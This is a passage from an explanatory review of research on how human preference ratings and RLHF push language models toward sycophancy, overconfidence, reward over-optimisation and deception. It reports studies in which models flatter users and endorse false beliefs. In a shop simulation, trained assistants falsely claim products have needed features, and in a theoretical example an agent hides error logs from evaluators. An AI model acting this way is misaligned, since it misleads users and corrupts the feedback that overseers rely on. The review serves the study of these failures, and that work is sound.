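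The same replies changed how participants saw the dispute. Those who received affirmation rated themselves 62% more in the right in the first experiment and 25% more in the second. They were also 28% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A developer who saw only the quality ratings would conclude that the affirming model gave better advice.

This study measures approval of the user's conduct, not factual error. A reply such as "you did what was right for you" may contain no checkable claim, and a forum's verdict doesn't establish whether a reply is true. The results bear on truthfulness in one respect, because a truthful answer must not mislead by omission. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. Participants gave higher ratings to advice that included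 less about the other side, though the experiments can't separate the effect of the omission from the effect of the praise.

### Sounding sure

A confident tone can raise an answer's rating directly, if people like it, or indirectly, if it stops them noticing mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for both effects. They asked crowdworkers to judge how-to answers, product descriptions and news summaries from several language models. One group gave each text a quality score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request.

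Comparing the two sets of judgements showed that refusals lowered the quality scores most. Factual errors and details that misrepresented the material in the prompt also lowered them, but much less. The sizes of these effects depend on which errors the crowdworkers noticed. They agreed with each other far more about refusals than about factual errors, as one would expect, since a refusal is easier to spot than a wrong date.

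The researchers then added a hidden instruction to some prompts, telling the model to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of texts, excluding refusals, that each group marked as factually wrong.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
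|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found more errors in the assertive texts than in the ordinary or cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found fewer. For every error that crowdworkers marked, the researchers found about eleven in the assertive texts, five in the ordinary ones and fewer than two in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p for each pair of texts, at a median rate of over £13 an hour across the experiments, which suggests that most spent less than three minutes on a pair.

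The exact ratios should be treated with caution. The researchers checked 300 texts across five versions of the instructions (the other two varied how complex the language was). If they split the texts evenly, each of their figures is based on about 60 texts, of which roughly six to fourteen were faulty. They also knew what they were testing for. The crowdworkers' figures come from a larger sample and still run in the wrong direction, with fewer errors reported in assertive texts than in cautious ones.

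Raters' general impression of a text also seems to affect how accurate they think it is. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that the model had written for a different prompt. These texts were irrelevant but no more likely to be false. The crowdworkers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked these texts as factually wrong more often. So even when raters score accuracy separately, their scores may reflect other qualities of the text.

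Texts perceived as more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may simply come across as more assured. A model can evidently earn good ratings without sounding so certain, because at the same quality score, texts from Cohere's Command were less assertive than texts from Meta's Llama 2. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

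The cautious texts received the lowest quality scores of any version, although the researchers had found the fewest factual errors in them. The low scores may not be a direct penalty for honesty about one's limits, because the instruction had told the models to write defensively, as if unfamiliar with the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin, an answer that deserves a low rating. The instruction also raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The cautious texts contained fewer errors partly because they made fewer claims.

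The low scores for refusals, and the few hearts refusals got from users of Meta's assistant, are limited evidence about abstention. A model can summarise an article it is given, so a refusal to do so deserves a low score. But neither result shows how people rate "I don't know" when the model would otherwise answer wrongly, or how they rate specific uncertainty, such as "this is probably the 1952 edition, but check the title page". Instructions to raters may also affect these ratings, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests.

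### Citing sources

Citations should help truthful answers, because they give the reader something to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people reward citations that support the claims they are attached to. Visitors to their website put questions to two anonymous models that could search the web, then voted for the better answer. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks and added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model, much as in the analysis of agreement above.

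Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209, so each unit of difference on the researchers' normalised scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.23. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334. To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers used a language model to compare claims with the pages cited for them in about 800 conversations. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that supported the claim, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

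These correlations come from a fairly small sample labelled by a model, so they don't prove that adding irrelevant citations to an answer would win it votes. An irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false, but it gives the voter no good reason to trust the claim more. These voters were users who had asked their own questions and had links to the cited pages.

Researchers judging answers in their own field reacted differently from Search Arena's voters. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its 102 initial raters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. They tended to prefer answers with supporting citations (coefficient +0.155) and to reject those with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). The number of citations barely mattered (0.039), and length (0.141) mattered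 less than half as much as it did to Search Arena's voters. A second expert from a similar background agreed with the original vote about 82% of the time, while experts in Search Arena agreed with users on 68% of votes, not counting ties.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and estimated that more citations slightly hurt an answer. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation count lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8 points. The sign for citation count differs from SciArena's own estimate, probably because Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their variety and adjusted for the length and content of the answers. Both estimates are small, and neither suggests that a long list of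 references impressed these raters. In a second dataset, with only 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

So raters who know the subject and can open the sources do reward well-supported answers. But the two sites differ in more than their raters' expertise. SciArena gave both models the same retrieved papers and removed decorative formatting, so its raters had fewer superficial differences to respond to, and its questions were about research rather than shopping or the news. Knowledge, training, access to sources and a plainer display may each explain part of the improvement.

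Developers who can't afford such raters often use language models as judges. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four models without access to the cited papers, so the models couldn't check whether the sources supported the answers. A wider spread of sources, which is a sign of good sourcing, raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with these judges, three to four times the effect it had on the researchers.

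## How can a small bias in ratings grow into many false answers?

In Sharma and colleagues' analysis of crowdworkers' choices, the most influential feature of an answer raised its chance of being preferred from 50% to only about 56%. The preference for agreement was therefore slight, but strong optimisation can magnify it. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes a model endorse more of its users' false beliefs, and by how much.

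### How 60% becomes 76%

In one of their example prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure. This belief is false. Suppose the base model endorses it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Suppose also that whenever raters compare an endorsing answer with a correcting one, 60% prefer the endorsing answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every endorsing answer then has a reward $\ln(1.5)$, or about 0.41, higher than every correcting one.

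The ideal trained model is again the base model reweighted by reward. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, where a larger $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure, it is

$$\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

The denominator $Z_x(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base model, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

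At $\beta = 1$, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of 1.5. At $\beta = 5$, they rise by a factor of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. This takes the odds from $0.3/0.7$, about 0.43, to about 3.25, which raises the probability of endorsement from 30% to 76%. If only 40% of raters prefer endorsement, the odds fall by the same factors instead.

| Optimisation pressure | Endorsement if 60% of raters prefer it | Endorsement if 40% of raters prefer it |
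|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 39% | 22% |
| β = 2 | 49% | 16% |
| β = 5 | 76% | 5% |
| β = 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

At $\beta = 10$, the model in the middle column gives 96% of users the false answer that muscle turns into fat, although 40% of raters would have preferred the correction. Strong optimisation makes the model give almost every user the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer. This also happens when the majority prefers the true answer, so strong optimisation is harmful only when the majority prefers the false one. The values of $\beta$ are illustrative, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

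Best-of-N selection is even less sensitive to how many raters prefer the false answer. In this example every endorsement outscores every correction, so the user gets an endorsement whenever the N candidates include at least one. The probability of that is $1 - 0.7^4$ with four candidates, which is again 76%, and over 99% with sixteen. These figures would be the same if only 51% of raters preferred endorsement, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. In practice some corrections outscore some endorsements, which weakens the effect.

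### The general condition

Real answers to the same prompt earn different rewards for many reasons, including length and tone. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a more general result. Let $A$ equal 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the probability of endorsement is

$$P_{\beta}(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

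The covariance is positive when, among the answers the base model would write, endorsing answers have a larger weight $e^{\beta r}$ on average than correcting ones. Training then makes endorsement more common. The proof isn't specific to sycophancy, so $A$ could also stand for an invented citation or an overconfident tone.

An equivalent form of the result separates the direction of the change from its size:

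$$P_{\beta}(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of endorsing and correcting answers in the base model, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights within each group. Endorsement rises if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The product $p_1 p_0$ is 0.21 when the base model endorses the belief 30% of the time but about 0.01 when it does so 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears if the base model strongly favours the correct answer whatever the user believes.

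The gain in percentage points is small only if the base model is very unlikely to endorse the false belief. With the same raters and $\beta = 5$, endorsement rises from 1% to about 7%, a gain of 6 points instead of 46, although its odds still grow 7.6 times. At $\beta = 10$, it would reach 37%. The beliefs most at risk are those the model is uncertain about. Raters are probably often uncertain about them too, since Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers chose corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

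### Which comparisons create the bias

Under weak optimisation pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, and the condition simplifies to whether endorsing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. If they do, endorsement increases. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two means the mean reward gap.

Only mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it, can produce this gap. A comparison between two endorsing answers may show which is clearer, but it contains no information about whether raters prefer endorsement to correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias as the average log-odds over mixed pairs:

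$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{endorsing answer wins})}{1 - P(\text{endorsing answer wins})}\right].$$

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive as long as $B$ is positive and large compared with the error in the fit.

$B$ can be negative even when endorsement wins most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten endorsing answers sound sensible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsement wins 54% of mixed comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09, because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. Very gentle training would make this model slightly less likely to endorse the belief. At $\beta = 1$, however, endorsement would rise from 30% to about 37%, because training suppresses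 the fawning answers and promotes the sensible-sounding ones. The mean gap therefore predicts only the effect of the first steps of training. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which a few exceptionally well-rated corrections become dominant once the training pressure is high enough.

The bias favours answers that agree with whoever is asking, so it can raise the ratings of such answers for users on both sides of an issue. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side won't remove it. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward agreement in general.

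### Do real reward models have this bias?

Shapira and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, the trivia collection TriviaQA and similar sets. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user disputed the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt. It was told to support the user's position in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

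The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the corrections did on the rest. The share favouring agreement was slightly higher when the user disputed the model's answer, and the three reward models gave similar results despite their different sizes. An average over all the questions would hide the fact that a reward model can score true answers higher on most questions and still push a language model towards error on about a third of them.

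The researchers next tested whether these gaps predict the effects of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different language model, which had only had supervised training. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with users' errors more often on the prompts with a positive gap and less often on the others. This was expected, since the same reward model defined the groups and selected the answers. But the two sets of answers came from different language models, so the result shows that the bias carries over from one model's answers to another's. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' errors more often than the supervised version. This comparison covers only one pair of models and can't show which part of the training was responsible.

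Instructions to support the user may also have made the agreeing answers more encouraging or less hedged. Shapira and colleagues, who didn't control for length or sentiment, point out that the reward models may have been responding to this style. It is therefore uncertain how well the 30% to 40% figure measures how much reward models favour agreement itself. But if the agreeing answers a model gives without such instructions are also more encouraging, training will promote them whichever quality earns the reward. The figure may not apply to commercial reward models, which are often much larger than these three.

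### Who causes the bias, and a proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that agree with the user, either out of kindness or because they share the user's false belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person who wrote the misconception also judges the correction. The researchers conjecture that training on such ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on ratings from separate labellers.

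They haven't tested this conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, and in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison they showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. That fits the conjecture, but the datasets differed in too many other ways to settle it. A better test would have users and independent labellers rate the same answers. The conjecture may also fail for some tasks, such as coding, because people who ask their own questions can often test the answers and would probably rate code poorly if it didn't run.

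Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the ratings alone and changes the reward. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from any answer that endorses it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is $\ln(1.5)$, exactly the advantage that endorsing answers had, and endorsement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF model, among all models that endorse the belief no more often than the base model. That model should therefore keep as much as possible of the other gains from training. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty that holds endorsement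 steady on average.

The penalty stops training from increasing the share of false answers, but it doesn't reduce the 30% that were false before training. It also requires the developer to know which prompts contain false beliefs. Penalising agreement in every prompt would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right, and a developer who could reliably tell which users are right could reward true answers directly. Agreement is also hard to detect, because users often imply a belief through the way they frame a question, and an answer can endorse it just as indirectly. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

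Shapira and colleagues present no experiment on the correction, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. No one has yet tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the model's usefulness than a cruder one.

### When the reward model is wrong about the raters

In this theory, the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. Real reward models make mistakes, and optimisation favours the answers they overrate. If optimisation continues past some point, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

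Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, because repeatedly asking people to rate the answers would have cost too much. They called this model's scores the gold reward. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

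The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold reward closely followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this $\beta$ is unrelated to optimisation pressure.) Roughly, $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the losses that build up later. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, however high the proxy's score is. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates per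 prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

Simple random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the gold reward would rise on average by half as much as the proxy's score, and would not fall. The proxies' errors must have been more damaging than that, perhaps concentrated in the unusual answers that strong optimisation makes common.

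Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. At a given distance from the initial model, the gold reward was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their particular settings.

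Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the language model directly on preferences. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

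The gold reward in these experiments predicts what labellers would prefer, not whether an answer is true. Stopping training when this reward peaks gives the answers that the simulated labellers like most, but these may already be less accurate than earlier ones. A better reward model reduces over-optimisation, but it would more faithfully reproduce the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

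The best-known sycophantic update is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The company later wrote that the model had become noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

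Changing the weights can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary reward favours correcting a false belief by 0.3 and the thumbs signal favours endorsing it by 0.5. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the combined reward still favours correction, by 0.22. If it has half the weight, the combined reward favours endorsement by 0.10. The switch happens when the thumbs signal's weight passes 37.5%, so a developer could raise that weight several times without visible harm before another increase led the model to endorse the false belief. These numbers are made up, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

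Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but none of the evaluations that decided whether to release the model measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later described as the wrong call.

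The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem. In such tests, OpenAI usually measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users rate agreeable answers more highly, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the model then scores better on a test that counts those ratings. The testers' doubts were more informative because they came from a source other than user ratings.

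By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

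OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so we don't know how much that signal contributed. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account shows that a reward built partly from users' approval can accompany a change the developer considers harmful, and that measures of approval can miss the harm. It contains no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how many more false statements the model made.

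### Training a model to be warm

Answers may also become less accurate when developers train for a quality that people like but that seems unrelated to truth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing the facts. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies, without using any ratings.

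The original and warm versions of the models answered trivia, TruthfulQA and medical questions, as well as questions that invite conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average.

| Questions | Average increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical (MedQA) | 8.6 |
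| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages, presumably for particular models or harder conditions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and to 11 when they stated a wrong belief. It narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

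Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a test of school mathematics, so they hadn't generally lost knowledge or reasoning ability, although the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

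In the most informative control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models', so further training doesn't by itself make a model less accurate. When the researchers instructed the original models to be warm, without retraining them, accuracy often fell too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

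The researchers acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a preprint of the study, includes the rewriting instructions, which required the warm version to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. A model that learns to validate feelings may also start to validate claims, and a friendly style with less validation might reduce accuracy less. According to the preprint, the researchers also left out most answers in which a model refused or said it didn't know, so the results don't show whether warm models are more or less willing to admit ignorance.

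This experiment bears on usefulness ratings only indirectly, because it trained models by imitation rather than on ratings. If people reward warmth, as the heart reactions at Meta suggest, training on their ratings should make models warmer, and could cause some of the same loss of accuracy even if no rater preferred a false answer. By Shapira and colleagues' account, rewarding warmth increases falsehood whenever the base model's warmer answers are more often false. But ratings also partly reward accuracy, which could offset the loss, and this experiment had no such reward. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They haven't tested whether either method preserves both qualities.

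## What happens when the rater cannot check the answer?

A shopper asks an online store's chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution, because the product page doesn't list it. If the chatbot says yes, the shopper is pleased and, if asked for feedback right then, will probably rate the answer well. An honest "no" would disappoint the shopper and probably get a lower rating. The shopper finds out the truth when the television arrives, but by then the rating may already be part of the training data.

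Raters can only penalise errors they notice, and some errors they miss raise the rating. An unnoticed wrong date in a history answer leaves the rating roughly unchanged, but the false claim about the television raises it, because the rating depends on what the shopper expects from the television, and the shopper bases that expectation mostly on the chatbot's answer.

Suppose the shopper values a television with the right resolution at 1, one without it at −1, and buying nothing at 0. After hearing "yes", they believe the claim with probability $p$, so they expect a value of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ from buying. If $p$ is 0.9, they expect 0.8. If they rate the answer by this expectation, the false "yes" scores 0.8 higher than the honest "no", although the purchase is worth −1. The more the shopper trusts the chatbot, the higher they rate a false "yes". Shoppers who knew that it said "yes" to everyone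 would ignore the claim, but most see too few of its answers to find out.

### A theory of partly informed raters

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF optimises when evaluators see only part of what happened. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$. The evaluator sees some of it, infers what probably happened and rates the value they expect on that basis, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$. The evaluator can err in two directions:

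$$E^{+}(s) = \max\{0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\}, \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\{0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\}.$$

The first is overestimation and the second underestimation. Averaged over everything a model does, its apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}.$$

If the model that looks best to evaluators has a lower true value than the model that is really best, its apparent value minus its true value must be larger, since it looks at least as good. Evaluators must therefore overestimate it more than the best model, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the smaller underestimation overjustification, because the model gives up real performance to convince the evaluator that it did well.

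In their examples, an agent runs commands on a user's computer and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. If an installation fails, the agent can hide the error message. An evaluator who takes a clean log as a sign of success will then rate the failed attempt highly. Hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the evaluator suspects it strongly enough.

Overjustification, the other failure, happens when the evaluator is too suspicious. If the evaluator doubts that a quiet log means success, the agent earns a better rating by switching on detailed logging, even though the evaluator would rather not read it when the installation has worked. A chatbot might similarly pad a correct answer with evidence the user doesn't need. Overjustification makes answers less useful without making them false, so deceptive inflation is the greater threat to truthfulness.

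The theory assumes that evaluators reason consistently from what they see and that training finds the behaviour they rate highest. It shows which failures are possible, but not how often they occur.

### A shop where only the assistant can see the products

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a related problem in a simulated shop called Marketplace. The evaluators in Lang and colleagues' theory misjudge what has already happened, whereas a shopper may misjudge what will happen after the conversation. In Marketplace, a customer chooses among three products of the same type. Each product has a price and eight features, each of which is present, absent or unspecified. The assistant can see the full list, but the customer sees at most the prices.

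The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the lowest price. They question the assistant and then buy one of the products or nothing. The researchers define the customer's true utility as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if they buy nothing,} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature,} \\ c_{\min}/c_{\text{paid}} & \text{if it has the feature,} \end{cases}$$

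where $c_{\text{paid}}$ is the price paid and $c_{\min}$ the lowest price of any product on offer with that feature. In one test, two televisions had 8K resolution, at \$1,438 and \$1,860. Buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1, and buying the dearer one gives 0.77.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It visited two shops with different assistants and picked the service it found more satisfactory. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants. With immediate feedback, the customer compared the shops before learning how its purchases had turned out, and with hindsight feedback it compared them afterwards. In the "partial" version of hindsight feedback, it learned only whether the product it had bought met the requirement, as a real buyer would. In the "oracle" version, it received the full information.

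The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained with either proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
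| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback with PPO got almost perfect ratings, but its customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. Their average utility was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. During training, ratings rose while utility fell. The same happened when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and advised on online courses.

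The two PPO ratings convert to about 4.9 and 3.8 on the five-point scale that the customer used. A developer who chose between the assistants on these ratings would have picked the harmful one. The rating instructions tied the lowest score to misleading or incorrect information and the highest scores to accurate information, but the customer had no way to judge accuracy.

Because this customer was a language model, the researchers compared its choices with people's. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each chose between two shops, and the majority agreed with the model's choice every time. The model's purchasing decisions matched the participants' in 95% of cases. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result makes it less likely that the model was unusually easy to mislead.

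### What hindsight repairs

Hindsight feedback works because the assistant's words can't change the facts about a product, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. A false claim can still persuade the customer to buy, but the customer then learns that the product is unsuitable and prefers the other shop. In training, another language model can simulate these outcomes, provided it doesn't see the assistant's sales talk. Its predictions needn't be very good. PPO training still produced a positive utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, instead of the 70-billion-parameter model.

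Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that remains when the rater sees only the first $N$ steps of what follows. If each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the estimated difference in value between two assistants is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst rewards possible in one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This covers consequences that arrive after the rating, but it assumes that the rater observes the earlier ones.

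An example from the paper shows why that assumption matters. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at \$950 and the other at \$770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the \$950 one had them. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the purchase looked like a success, with a utility of 0.81. The customer learned nothing afterwards that showed the claim was false.

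Partial hindsight therefore rewards truth only about things the user later discovers. Users soon see the picture on a television they bought, but they may repeat a wrong date for a battle for years. The effects of medical or financial advice can take years to appear, and even then the user may not know whether the advice caused them.

The researchers next tested whether training in the shop had changed the models' truthfulness on other tasks. On a version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false option per question, the assistant trained with partial hindsight was more accurate than the one trained on immediate feedback. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B on two other benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM.

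| Test | Before | After immediate feedback | After hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, average on invented content | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The differences consistently favour hindsight, but they are weak evidence that the model became generally more truthful. In HaluEval, the model answers yes or no to whether a given response contains invented content. Guessing would get about half of a balanced set right, so even the best of these scores is poor. Detecting invented content in a given response is also a different task from writing a response without any.

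### How people rated the two assistants

Liang and colleagues then had 200 online participants act as customers in ten shopping scenarios. Half dealt with a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, chose from set questions about products, and read replies the models had generated beforehand. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

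| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, although one was much more likely to leave them with an unsuitable product. The immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other. How well a rating indicated true utility therefore depended partly on how the developer had trained the assistant.

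These participants weren't spending their own money or buying something they wanted, and real customers might check a specification before spending \$1,400. The two assistants' incentives also differed only in the timing of the feedback, which is rarely true of real products. The study is still better evidence about people than the simulated ratings are, and it shows that human ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in the quality of advice.

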